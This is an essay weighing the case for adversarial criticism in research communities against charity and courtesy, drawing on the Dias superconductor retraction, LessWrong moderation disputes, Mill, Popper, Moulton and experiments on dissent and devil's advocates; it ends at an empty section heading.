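# The case for adversarial discussion in research communities, and for criticising an idea's proponents

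## What adversarial discussion is and what the dispute is about

Adversarial discussion is discussion in which some participants try to show that a claim is wrong. Courts use it, with a lawyer for each side, and doctoral examinations, peer review and most philosophy seminars use looser forms of it. People who study or run research communities disagree about how much of it those communities should have. Some hold that a field learns faster when its members openly attack each other's claims and may also call the person behind a claim unreliable. Others think a field reaches the truth sooner through charity, courtesy and some deference to the people who build things.

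One dispute in physics involved criticism of both a claim and the person who made it. In 2020 Ranga Dias, then at the University of Rochester, and eight co-authors reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen carried current without resistance at 288 K (about 15 °C), under enormous pressure. Jorge Hirsch, a theorist in San Diego, attacked the data. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, against the wishes of all nine authors. Hirsch then told Chemistry World that the journal had received clear mathematical evidence that the paper's "raw data" were not raw data. Dias answered that the retraction concerned only the methodology. James Hamlin of the University of Florida examined Dias's earlier work and concluded that Dias had plagiarised as much as a fifth of a doctoral thesis, according to Banks (2023), in *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to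 move on from retractions*. Meanwhile a preprint server had barred Hirsch from posting for six months, over language that its staff considered inflammatory and unprofessional. The University of Rochester's first inquiries found no misconduct, but in 2024 the university concluded that Dias, who had denied the charges, had committed it.

On a web forum, the whole dispute could take four comments: a claim, a refutation, a remark that the claim's author is often wrong, and a request that everyone be kinder.

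### Target, role and manner

One choice in criticising an idea is whether to target the claim or its proponent (the person who puts forward or defends it). Hirsch's argument about the data was object-level criticism, meaning criticism of the claim itself, and would have been just as strong whoever had written the paper. Hamlin's finding of plagiarism in Dias's thesis was criticism of the proponent, because it concerned Dias's conduct as a source of claims. Plagiarism in a thesis has no effect on whether a material superconducts, but it does affect how far to trust measurements that nobody else has made.

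Critics also differ in whether they act as opponents or helpers, though the two roles overlap more than one might expect. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Zack Davis (2026) describes emailing a friend, Said Achmiz, about a passage that readers had misunderstood. Achmiz, who was trying to help, found the rewrite confusing too, and then pointed out where Davis's favourite analogy failed. Davis eventually cut the analogy, which made the passage duller but clearer, and thanks Achmiz for refusing to back down.

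Manner here means how harsh a criticism is. A criticism is harsh if it expresses hostility or contempt beyond the opposition that any criticism expresses. The philosopher Trudy Govier draws much the same line. A blunt remark may or may not be harsh. *Conversational Cultures* (2018), an essay by a writer who signs as Ruby, quotes Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of nuclear planning at the RAND Corporation. Ellsberg, the youngest person at the table, offered an opinion at an early meeting, and the strategist Herman Kahn replied, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg felt a warm glow, because his friends on the student newspaper at Harvard had talked that way. Ruby contrasts this with an invented junior analyst who hears a similar verdict from a senior manager and concludes that nobody in the room is interested. One memory and one piece of fiction prove little about how often either reaction occurs, but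 they show that the listener's expectation of respect can matter more than the wording.

A person can accept one of these kinds of criticism and reject the others. A referee may criticise a paper severely and think it improper to mention the author's last three mistakes. A journalist may list a forecaster's failures politely. Many people write with contempt about an argument whose author they admire. Much of the dispute comes from treating these kinds of criticism as one, so that when someone objects to contempt, others respond by defending the need to expose errors.

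Criticism of a claim cannot be fully separated from criticism of its author, though. Ruby points out that showing a claim to be wrong also gives some evidence, however slight, that its author reasoned badly or knew too little. This slightly lowers the author's standing even if the critic never mentions them.

### The forums and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Much of the recent argument about adversarial discussion has taken place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and many people write on both. LessWrong is a public forum for essays on reasoning and, increasingly, on artificial intelligence, where readers vote posts and comments up or down. It grew out of the Sequences, essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s to teach people to think more accurately. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that machines much smarter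 than people would probably kill everyone. After the original site fell into disrepair, a team under Oliver Habryka began rebuilding it in 2017. The Effective Altruism Forum is the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

Yudkowsky matters to the debate because he wrote much of the community's doctrine on how to argue, and because he is the proponent whose reliability people most often argue about. One of his rules is to discuss an idea as though it had no author before discussing the psychology of those who believe it. Davis (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism*, accepts this rule for essays about ideas but denies that it applies when the subject is the author.

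The dispute culminated in August 2025, when Habryka banned Achmiz, the friend who had disliked the analogy, from LessWrong for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) describes spending about a hundred hours almost every year trying to make Achmiz a better commenter. The announcement is probably the best statement of the case against unsparing critics, partly because Habryka concedes so much to them. Habryka reports that some users tend to say the site forces you to get your arguments together. Others say that you put a great deal of work into a post, and then commenters tear apart some detail the argument never needed while implying that you are stupid. Habryka thinks both are right, and that Achmiz's comments often caused both impressions.

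Davis replies that commenters can only force authors to get their arguments together by pointing out what is wrong, including minor things. Davis also notices that the unhappy users never say the commenters were mistaken, and infers that bad arguments are not a widespread problem on the site. That inference is weak because Habryka was summarising many conversations, and what a summary leaves out is poor evidence of what people thought.

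### The case for open opposition

In its strongest short form the case runs as follows.

1. People who have reached a conclusion go on looking for reasons to keep it, so an opponent, who is looking for reasons against it, finds errors that the author misses.
2. Groups tend to fall in with the majority. A member who sincerely disagrees out loud makes it easier for the rest to think for themselves.
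3. Nobody has time to check every claim. Readers have to decide whom to believe, and an author's track record (how often, and how badly, past claims turned out wrong) is evidence for that decision.
4. Such evidence helps only if people may publish it, and they should not have to refute each of the author's arguments first.
5. Answering critics takes authors time and can cost them standing. Some will stop writing, but the errors that would otherwise survive cost readers more.
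6. Demands for a kinder tone let authors deflect criticism that they cannot answer, and they tempt critics to soften the content along with the wording.
7. Members of the field see the criticism, drop the false claims and stop building on them.

Davis (2023), in *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”*, explains the opening step: debate sets two biased searches for arguments against each other, and an audience can then weigh the results. For Davis, a critical comment is meant to warn readers who might otherwise be misled, so the criticised author's feelings, and even their improvement, are secondary. "Arguing is not a punishment!" Davis writes in the reply to Habryka.

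The argument depends on some of these steps more than others. If opponents did not find errors that authors miss, or if a field ignored those errors, adversarial discussion would burden authors for no benefit. *On Different Discussion Traditions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains of the second problem: people in both communities often thank the critic and change nothing. The post gives no count, so this is one writer's impression. The argument depends less on the steps about track records, because a community could forbid all talk of people's records and still have good reason to attack their claims.

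### The case for charity, courtesy and deference

Almost all opponents of adversarial discussion want errors corrected. They disagree with its supporters about what it takes to find errors, and about who will stay in the community to make claims worth checking.

Charity here means taking a claim in its most reasonable sense before judging it. Farnam Street's *How Charitable are you Supposed to be* gives four rules from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A critic should restate the opponent's position so well that the opponent thanks them for it, list points of agreement, mention anything they have learned, and only then criticise. The rules help critics avoid refuting something that nobody believes, and they are compatible with opposition, since Dennett also tells critics to point out obvious contradictions forcefully. But following them takes time, and a reader who is good at repairing other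 people's arguments may end up crediting the author with the repair.

The argument for courtesy starts from the observation in Lenz's *Why adversarial criticism is antithetical to truth* (2020) that academics risk far more reputation by proposing an idea than by criticising one, which puts people with new ideas at a disadvantage. Janice Moulton had complained decades earlier that treating opposition as the standard method narrows the questions philosophers ask. Harshness puts people with new ideas at a further disadvantage. Duncan Sabien's essay *Killing Socrates* quotes a report that LessWrong authors, asked what would get them to write more, named harsh comments as a major reason for not posting. On this view, a forum that treats its authors harshly ends up with little to criticise.

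Habryka describes two ways for a community to go bad. In the "sneer attractor", people tear things down without saying exactly what is wrong, and readers fill in whatever complaint they like. In the "LinkedIn attractor", members protect each other's reputations and nobody criticises a colleague publicly. Habryka fears both and admits that Achmiz helped hold off the LinkedIn attractor, but banned him mainly out of fear of the sneer attractor. One commenter on the ban announcement saw no dilemma, arguing that people who think candour requires cruelty lack a skill.

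Deference is believing a claim because of who holds it, without having checked the argument. Everyone does it, including experts. David Ceperley, a physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote a commentary for *Nature* on a later superconductor paper by Dias's group. He told Banks that the journal had given him the accepted manuscript without the data files or the referees' comments. Ceperley therefore had little choice but to rely on the journal's peer review. The argument for deferring to builders is that they have shown they can do the work, while a critic may have shown only an ability to find faults.

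The superconductor case is a problem for that argument. In 2021 Dias had a prize from *Physics World* and a place on *Time* magazine's list of rising innovators, while Hirsch had spent years rejecting the standard theory of superconductivity, a view few colleagues share. A reader who judged them by standing would have sided with the wrong person. But this is a single case, and it is famous because standing misled people, whereas cases in which an eminent physicist's data were fine rarely make the news.

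### Belief as a matter of degree

Both camps appeal to evidence, which on LessWrong has a fairly exact meaning from probability theory. A belief is a probability, and evidence raises or lowers it. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

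Suppose readers of a forum object to 30% of true claims, through misunderstanding or bad temper, and to 90% of false ones. If someone objects to the claim that had 4 to 1 odds of being true, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the new odds are 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. Equivalently, of 100 such claims, 80 are true and 20 are false. Readers object to 24 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones, so 24 of the 42 claims they object to are true, or about 57%.

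If readers object to nine in ten claims whether true or false, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence for or against a claim. Silence is no evidence either on a forum where nobody ever objects. An outsider who goes by the reaction alone therefore learns nothing about whether a claim is true from a sneering community or a mutually flattering one.

An objection usually has content, though, that a reader may be able to check. Davis (2025), in *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant*, gives an example from one of his own posts, which had implied that the continuous functions on the real line form a normed space under the uniform norm. That norm measures a function by the least upper bound of its absolute value. A commenter pointed out that a norm has to be finite, while a function such as f(x) = x grows without limit and so would have an infinite norm. Anyone who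 has followed this argument knows that the claim is false, so it no longer matters whether Davis is usually careful or whether the commenter has a degree.

Another commenter there remarked that a reader who cannot follow the mathematics can simply adopt a correction from someone known to be good at mathematics, but has to suspend judgment when a stranger says the same thing. Replying to Davis, Habryka argued that outside technical fields where claims are easy to verify, a criticism is nearly always an invitation to a long exchange, and whether to accept depends a good deal on who is asking.

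## How opposition finds errors

People who have reached a conclusion seldom look for evidence against it. In *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, a post on the blog In Due Course, the University of Toronto philosopher Joseph Heath recounts noticing this in himself after he failed one of the psychologist Peter Wason's puzzles. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and hears whether each one fits. Most players guess something like "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear yes both times, and announce the wrong rule. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. A player can discover that only by proposing a triple that doesn't fit their own guess, such as 1, 2, 3. Heath then asked himself how much time he had spent investigating what would prove his philosophical views false, and answered "very little".

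Someone who doubted the guess would have tried 1, 2, 3 straight away. An author and an opponent look for different things, so together they check more than either would alone. A conscientious author can attempt both searches, but people are bad at looking for faults in their own work.

### Judging other people's arguments

In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber describe lone reasoners as biased, because they mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe, and lazy, because they do not check whether those reasons are any good. In a group, they think, the bias does less harm and may even save effort. An account of their theory quoted in Discover's *Is Reasoning Built for Winning Arguments, Rather Than Finding Truth?* describes it as "a form of division of cognitive labor". Each member finds the points in favour of one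 option and against the others, which is easier than weighing everything.

This works only if people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Otherwise the group would just pool its mistakes. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, which Mercier co-wrote. They had 237 people solve five short logic problems online, choosing among five answers and writing a reason for each choice. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and reason as someone else's, and told the participant that they had earlier given a different answer.

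After the researchers described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, and the main analysis excluded them. Of the 108 who remained, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong (66%) than when it was right (41%). A second experiment, with 174 people, added a round to check that seeing the problems twice did not explain the result, and 58% rejected their own argument.

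People who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to spot the trick than those who had not (64% against 41%), so the remaining sample was weaker at logic than the original one. Still, the argument was the same both times, and only its supposed author and the reader's side had changed.

Mercier and Sperber also cite group experiments on another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show, say, E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people turn the 4, though nothing behind it could break the rule. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but when David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in groups,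 the success rate reached 80%. In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only once the others had convinced them.

The puzzle makes discussion look more effective than it usually is, though, because anyone who sees the answer can demonstrate it in a sentence or two. Few disputed claims in research can be demonstrated so quickly.

Mercier and Sperber also claim that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others. *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, a philosophical critique, objects that their case requires that getting other people to believe whatever you already believe is an advantage, and denies that it is. The critique may well be right, but the case for adversarial discussion doesn't depend on the evolutionary claim. It depends only on the difference in how strictly people judge, whatever produced it.

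### The invitation to refute

John Stuart Mill made the main argument for opposition in *On Liberty* (1859). He was arguing against censorship, but much of what he wrote applies to any group that wants to believe true things. People may presume an opinion true because everyone has had the chance to contest it and nobody has refuted it, or they may assume it true in order to stop anyone from refuting it. Only the first gives them a reason for confidence. Mill writes that our best-founded beliefs rest on nothing but "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

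Mill used Newton's physics as his example of a secure belief. He argued in 1859 that people could not be as sure of it as they were if nobody were allowed to question it. The example was better than he could have known, because sixty years later eclipse observations favoured Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's.

Karl Popper was a student in Vienna in 1919, when Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations supported Einstein's theory of gravitation. In *Science*, a lecture to fellow philosophers, Popper (1957) recalls the excitement. Einstein had predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight, so that stars near the edge of the Sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by comparing photographs of the same stars taken during an eclipse and at night. If the photographs had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory.

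That summer Popper had been helping the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper described a child's case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that his experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child (he needed to prove he dared to commit a crime) and also a man who dies trying to save one (he needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue). Since Adler could have explained any case, his thousand cases did not support the theory.

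Popper concluded that a genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it, and that confirmations count only when they come from predictions that could easily have failed. He added that people can always rescue a refuted theory by reinterpreting it or adding an assumption, but that doing so lowers its scientific standing. Mill required that the audience be free to attack a claim, and Popper also required that the claim be definite enough for an attack to succeed. A forum where everyone is free to criticise can still fail Popper's condition if its posts are too vague to be refuted.

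### What surviving criticism proves

Suppose a claim has been open to criticism for some time and nobody has sunk it, meaning that nobody has persuaded the field to drop it. How much more should a reader now believe it? Popper disliked the question. He held that tests can "corroborate" a theory, and set this against the attempt to describe theories as more or less probable. For those who do treat belief as a matter of degree, Bayes' rule gives an answer. Let p be the probability that the claim was true before anyone criticised it, q the chance that critics sink a false claim, and f the chance that they sink a true one. Then

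probability that a surviving claim is true = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The numerator is the share of claims that are true and survive, and the denominator is the share of all claims that survive. Equivalently, surviving multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − f)/(1 − q).

Take 1,000 claims, half of them true, so that p is 0.5.

| q: chance of sinking a false claim | f: chance of sinking a true claim | True claims that survive | False claims that survive | Share of survivors that are true |
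|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 475 | 400 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 475 | 100 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 250 | 50 | 83% |

Surviving weak criticism raises a reader's confidence in a claim only from 50% to 54%. If the critics become good at finding false claims while rarely rejecting true ones, the figure rises to 83%, which is the effect that supporters of adversarial discussion hope for. If they also start rejecting 30% of the true claims, the surviving claims are slightly less reliable than with the more careful critics, and the field loses 150 true claims instead of 25.

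In the last row, critics reject nine in ten false claims and half of the true ones, and the claims that survive are just as trustworthy as those in the second row. Someone who looked only at the surviving claims would think the two communities equally good, though the one in the last row has rejected 225 more true claims. People who praise a tough field for the quality of what gets through can make this mistake, because they don't see the true claims it rejected.

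Competent critics can still have a low q if they examine few of the claims. Suppose they examine only a quarter of them, and refute 80% of the false claims they examine and 20% of the true ones. Over all claims, q is then 0.2 and f is 0.05, as in the top row. A reader who knows that an unrefuted claim was examined can be 80% sure of it, while one who knows that nobody examined it should stay at 50%. The absence of a refutation is therefore weak evidence until you know who tried to find one, which is a more practical form of Mill's point about opportunity.

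Adding critics helps less than one might expect. Imagine seven who work independently, each with a 20% chance of sinking a false claim and a 5% chance of sinking a true one, where one success is enough. Together they sink 79% of the false claims, but also 30% of the true ones, which is close to the third row. What would help is a way for authors to answer bad criticisms, so that one mistaken objection among seven does not finish off a sound claim. (Answering them costs the author time, which is a separate problem.)

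Real values of q and f are hard to find, but the experiment by Trouche and colleagues allows a rough calculation. Participants who thought they were reading a stranger's argument rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. Before this step, 41% of their answers had been right, while 26 of the 48 arguments they accepted (54%) supported the right answer. So one round of silent judgment by an ordinary opponent was useful, but it also discarded four in ten good arguments. Nobody could reply in that experiment, so a live discussion might reject more of the bad arguments and fewer of the good ones.

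### Debate and the courts

Zack Davis, whose account of debate as two biased searches began the case for opposition, treats the adversarial court as a close variant of debate in *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”*. The main addition is a judge or jury who announces a verdict, which later cases can cite. If we extend the comparison to criticism, the claim is the defendant, the critics are the prosecution, q is the conviction rate of the guilty and f is that of the innocent. Criminal courts try hard to keep f low by giving the accused a lawyer and putting the burden of proof on the prosecution, and they accept that some guilty people will go free as a result. Forums and journals have rules for making criticisms, but few have anything like a defence lawyer for an author who is right but argues badly.

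Davis thinks debate is a poor design. Ideal reasoners who started from the same assumptions and shared their evidence would come to agree, and could not predict which of them would change their mind. Human debaters instead take fixed, predictable sides. Davis calls this arrangement crazy, though it beats one person rationalising alone. Three of debate's faults matter for research.

Debate mostly benefits onlookers, because debaters rarely change their minds. Mill similarly argued that the clash of opinions benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander" but may make partisans more sectarian.

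Opponents get involved only after someone has chosen a hypothesis to debate. There are far more possible hypotheses than anyone could argue about, and choosing one worth debating may take more evidence than settling it afterwards. If so, most of the thinking happens before the debate begins, without the opponents.

Finally, a defence lawyer who finds evidence that would help the prosecution has no reason to mention it, and the prosecution may never find it. The problem is worse in research, where the author often holds all the data. Jorge Hirsch's case against the superconductivity paper depended on what Ranga Dias's group had presented as raw data. An opponent cannot find a fault in a file that the author has not released. Courts partly fix this with disclosure rules, and journals do something similar when they require authors to publish their data.

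Davis adds that if people can win arguments with tools that work equally well whether they are right or wrong, the discussion reaches the right answer only by luck. Eloquence and stamina are such tools. The more they decide which claims survive, the closer q and f get in the formula, and when the two are equal, surviving criticism is no evidence that a claim is true.

The obvious alternative is for everyone to act as if they were on the same side. Davis worries that this will introduce errors that a designated adversary would have had a reason to correct. *On "aiming for convergence on truth"*, a LessWrong post on a related exchange between Davis and Duncan Sabien, mostly sides with Sabien, who wants people to aim for convergence on truth and to act as though others are doing the same. Cooperation helps with faults that the author knows about and might otherwise hide. It helps much less with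 faults the author cannot see, which opposition is better suited to finding, and Wason's puzzles suggest that there are plenty of those.

### Moulton's objections, and Heath's defence

The philosopher Janice Moulton criticised the survival argument in a 1983 essay, republished as *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (Moulton 2003). She first states the argument fairly. Its defenders hold that a thesis which withstands the strongest opposition is more likely to be correct than one which does not, and that any milder test would favour the thesis. Her target is what she calls the Adversary Paradigm, the assumption that extreme opposition, usually by counterexample, is the only way, or at least the best way, to evaluate philosophical work. She would have little objection to the method as one procedure among many, though she remarks that hostile conditions are unlikely to bring out the best reasoning. Hicks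 (2013), in *The Adversarial Method*, stresses this concession and complains that philosophers then arguing about the subject online had overlooked her. Moulton gives examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common the problems she describes are.

Heath's blog post defends a practice that has been criticised, in which philosophers listen to a talk and then explain, one after another, why the speaker is wrong. He distinguishes this from being unpleasant by comparing philosophers with surgeons, whom he knows through his wife, an academic surgeon. He says surgeons swear and shout at each other, yet ask very gentle questions after a research talk and then criticise the study harshly in the corridor. They told him that a bad study would never get published, or that the referees would catch the mistakes. But when the same surgeons review the treatment of patients in their own hospital, where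 nobody else will check, they ask hard questions. Philosophers have no controlled trials or replications, so Heath thinks a roomful of people trying to refute the speaker is the only check on their work.

The argument for a hostile question period is therefore weaker in fields that have more other checks. The surgeons' confidence in referees may be misplaced, though, since *Nature*'s referees let the Dias paper through.

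Some of Moulton's objections imply that q is lower than it looks. One is that debate isolates claims. Two people can argue only if they share some premises, so critics take a single claim and grant the rest for the sake of argument. But claims usually belong to systems of ideas. When a critic defeats one argument, its proponent can patch it or find another with the same conclusion, so a critic may win every exchange without having refuted the system. Moulton thinks it could be more effective to ignore the particular points and build a rival system. Popper's remark about rescued theories partly answers this objection, since each patch weakens the theory, but only if somebody keeps track of the patches. That is hard to do in a question period and easier in a long review of someone's work.

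Moulton's complaint about "programmatic" claims also concerns q. A philosopher making such a claim offers a few examples that fit a theory and promises to work out the details later, so any counterexample becomes one more thing to deal with later. Moulton had noticed papers that mostly refute other people and end with a sketch of this kind, too brief to refute. She says that once-popular programmatic claims, such as the theory that we perceive private "sense-data" rather than objects, went out of fashion because people gave up hope that anyone would supply the details, not because anyone disproved them.

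Moulton is right that attack by counterexample misses claims too elastic to refute, but opponents can also attack such claims by asking what would count against them. Heath did this when a distinguished colleague gave a talk arguing that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which reads like a list of absolute rights, is really about consequences, and reinterpreted each major right accordingly. Heath asked what someone would have to write to produce a right that could not be reinterpreted in this way. The colleague had no answer, and admitted afterwards that he had never thought about it. Popper might have asked Adler the same question. A community could train its critics to ask it, though this one example doesn't show how often they do.

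Some anecdotal evidence supports Heath on q in general. A reader of his post who had moved from philosophy to education research said they missed the rigour, because presenters in education got away with leaps of logic that a philosophy audience would have challenged. The reader also thought critics could be rigorous without being harsh.

Other, less discussed parts of Moulton's essay imply that f is too high. She says that under the paradigm, philosophers recognise only deductive reasoning aimed at an opponent, which must start from premises the opponent accepts. Many sound conclusions are not reached this way. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson grants that a fetus is a person, then imagines that you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. You would have the right to unplug yourself, so it does not follow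 from personhood alone that abortion is wrong.

Moulton admires the argument and thinks no argument could be more effective against opponents. But someone deciding about an abortion has to weigh many interacting considerations, including hardship, loyalty, shame and responsibility to other people. Any example that contained every relevant feature would just be another case of the same problem. A conclusion reached by weighing all these considerations may be right and still lose a debate, because an opponent can always pick one of them and produce a case where it fails.

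Mill partly agrees with Moulton. He thought that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, whereas in morals and politics the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons. A critic who treats a balance of reasons as a proof will reject true claims.

Heath has no real answer to this, and one of his admissions makes the problem worse. He says economists will sometimes suggest a better way of building your model, whereas philosophers "never have any positive suggestions", so a true claim with a bad argument gets no help from them. The claim can still survive because nobody announces a verdict and the speaker can go home and try again, which lowers f but, unfortunately, q as well. Mill conceded that purely negative criticism would be a poor final result and valued it as a means to positive knowledge, which somebody still has to produce.

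The formula does not account for Moulton's complaint that the paradigm narrows the questions people ask, because it takes the claims as given. She thinks philosophers choose their claims with an imaginary opponent in mind, usually the most extreme one available, and so write moral theories for egoists and theories of knowledge for sceptics. In her view, they argue over whether free will exists while no one explains what it would be. No value of q or f would show that better questions went unasked. Hicks concludes that the method suits disputes in which two positions really are opposed and one must be rejected, and that most people facing a dilemma are not in that situation.

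*The adversary paradigm*, a post on the argument blog *The Non Sequitur*, applies the point to invited speakers. If testing a view means finding someone to assert the opposite, there will always be demand for people who do so, however implausible their position. But an opponent who would deny a claim whatever the evidence does not test it. The post suggests that answering Holocaust deniers adds little to anyone's knowledge of the Holocaust and crowds out the questions that historians dispute.

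The formula also leaves out disputes in which each side has part of the truth, which Mill thought were the most common kind. He thought Rousseau was further from the truth than the admirers of eighteenth-century civilisation whom he attacked, but had grasped truths that they had missed. Critics would therefore have been wrong either to reject Rousseau's views entirely or to leave them unchallenged.

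Moulton's remaining objection is that defenders of adversarial philosophy are wrong to claim Socrates as a founder. Heath describes Socrates as going round Athens causing problems for people. Moulton points to several dialogues in which Plato contrasts Socrates' manner with that of hostile, jeering questioners. Socrates' jokes keep reluctant partners talking, which jokes at their expense would not do. His method, the elenchus, starts from premises the other person accepts and leads them to see that a belief was wrong. It succeeds only if it convinces that person, whereas the adversary method succeeds if it convinces the audience. A speaker beaten that way can always blame a poor performance and leave more attached to the belief than before.

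One of Heath's readers raised the same worry, that people defend their views more stubbornly when they face many objections, and recommended Daniel Dennett's rules for charitable criticism. Heath answered that philosophers do teach students to write that way, but restating a speaker's view in a question period uses up the time and sounds like a trap.

Whether it matters that authors dig in depends on who is supposed to learn from the argument. If it is the bystanders, as Mill and Davis think, a stubborn author does little harm to anyone else. That works for a large discipline with many uncommitted readers. But in a small field, nearly everyone able to follow the argument may have already taken a side, and then somebody has to persuade the authors themselves.

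## What sincere dissent does to a group

Advocates of open opposition argue that when one member of a group sincerely disagrees out loud, the others find it easier to think for themselves. This benefit is separate from any errors the dissenter finds. Whether it occurs matters a good deal in a small field with few bystanders left to convince.

Agreement can hide evidence even when everyone reasons well. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who models how beliefs spread, gives an example in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025). Each player privately draws three marbles from a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue ones, then announces in turn which colour they think is in the majority. Suppose the first three players have all said red, and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The first player must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth players' draws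 together contain at least as many reds as blues. The second and third announcements tip the balance slightly further towards red, so the fourth player says red as well, and so does everyone after that. Ten people can therefore agree on the basis of little more than the first draw.

Experimenters have run this game with paid volunteers, and the groups waste information much as the theory predicts. Occasionally a player ignores the earlier announcements and reports their own draw. That may lower the player's chance of being right, but it gives every later player new evidence.

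In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger frees the others to think, even if the challenger is wrong.

### A real opponent and an assigned one

Many organisations want the benefits of dissent without the conflict, so they appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a view whatever they believe. Nemeth doubted that this worked and tested it in two experiments, both published in 2001. She describes them in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (*Spirituality & Health*, 2018).

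In the first, each participant sat at a table with three other people, behind partitions, and communicated only by computer. The four had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth's team had picked a case in which people favour a low sum, and every participant chose less than $150,000. The messages that appeared to come from the others were scripted. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum, presented as their own opinion or as a devil's advocate role the experimenter had assigned. The arguments were word for word the same whether the dissent was sincere or assigned.

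Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and their thoughts were balanced between the two sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their initial position, which the researchers called cognitive bolstering.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested the technique under more favourable conditions. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same prepared objections in every condition. In one condition the accomplice was simply a dissenter. In three others the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the position they argued, or known to match it. Participants then wrote as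 many solutions as they could. Only authentic dissent (disagreement by someone who holds the opposing view) raised the number of solutions, and it also did best on a measure combining number and quality. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ from one another on any measure.

In the last of those conditions, the advocate used the same words as the real dissenter, and everybody knew the advocate believed them. Surprisingly, the experimenter's request to argue the position was still enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth's explanation is that a person playing a part can't be persuaded to change position, so listeners treat the exchange differently. It seems plausible that they use it to rehearse the defence of their own views.

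Because they used identical scripts, these experiments are good at isolating the cause but much less good at showing how much it matters. Nemeth's account gives the direction of the differences but not their size or the number of participants. If the groups were small, the experiments could easily have missed real differences between the three kinds of devil's advocate. Neither experiment measured whether anyone became more accurate, since there is no correct price for pain and suffering. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with the same scripts and a larger sample.

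*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) is the closest thing to an independent check, though it used a different measure. It put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, while in others they were split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured whether each group sought mainly information that supported its favourite. A real split did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. Confidence accounted for an important part of the effect, presumably because people who have just met a colleague who disagrees feel less sure of themselves. Each of the four conditions had only about 17 groups, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any estimate of the gap.

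An assigned opponent can still be useful. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), reviewing research on conflict in teams, cite a summary by Charles Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who faced no opposition. This is hard to reconcile with cognitive bolstering, unless people can gain from an advocate's points while also becoming more committed to their original view. The two lines of work measured different things, so both results may be right.

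An appointed critic can work well when the fault is demonstrable. If a referee points out that a proof divides by zero, the author has to fix it, even if an editor asked the referee to look for faults. The experiments suggest that appointed critics are less effective than sincere ones when they cannot demonstrate the point and the listener has to decide how hard to think about it, which is the more common situation outside mathematics.

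The devil's advocate was originally a Catholic Church official who, from 1587, argued against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her in person, and decided that his objection was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that the hearing improved the Church's scrutiny anyway. That may be so, but the episode is weak evidence for it, because the judges dismissed what he said.

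### Telling a group to criticise

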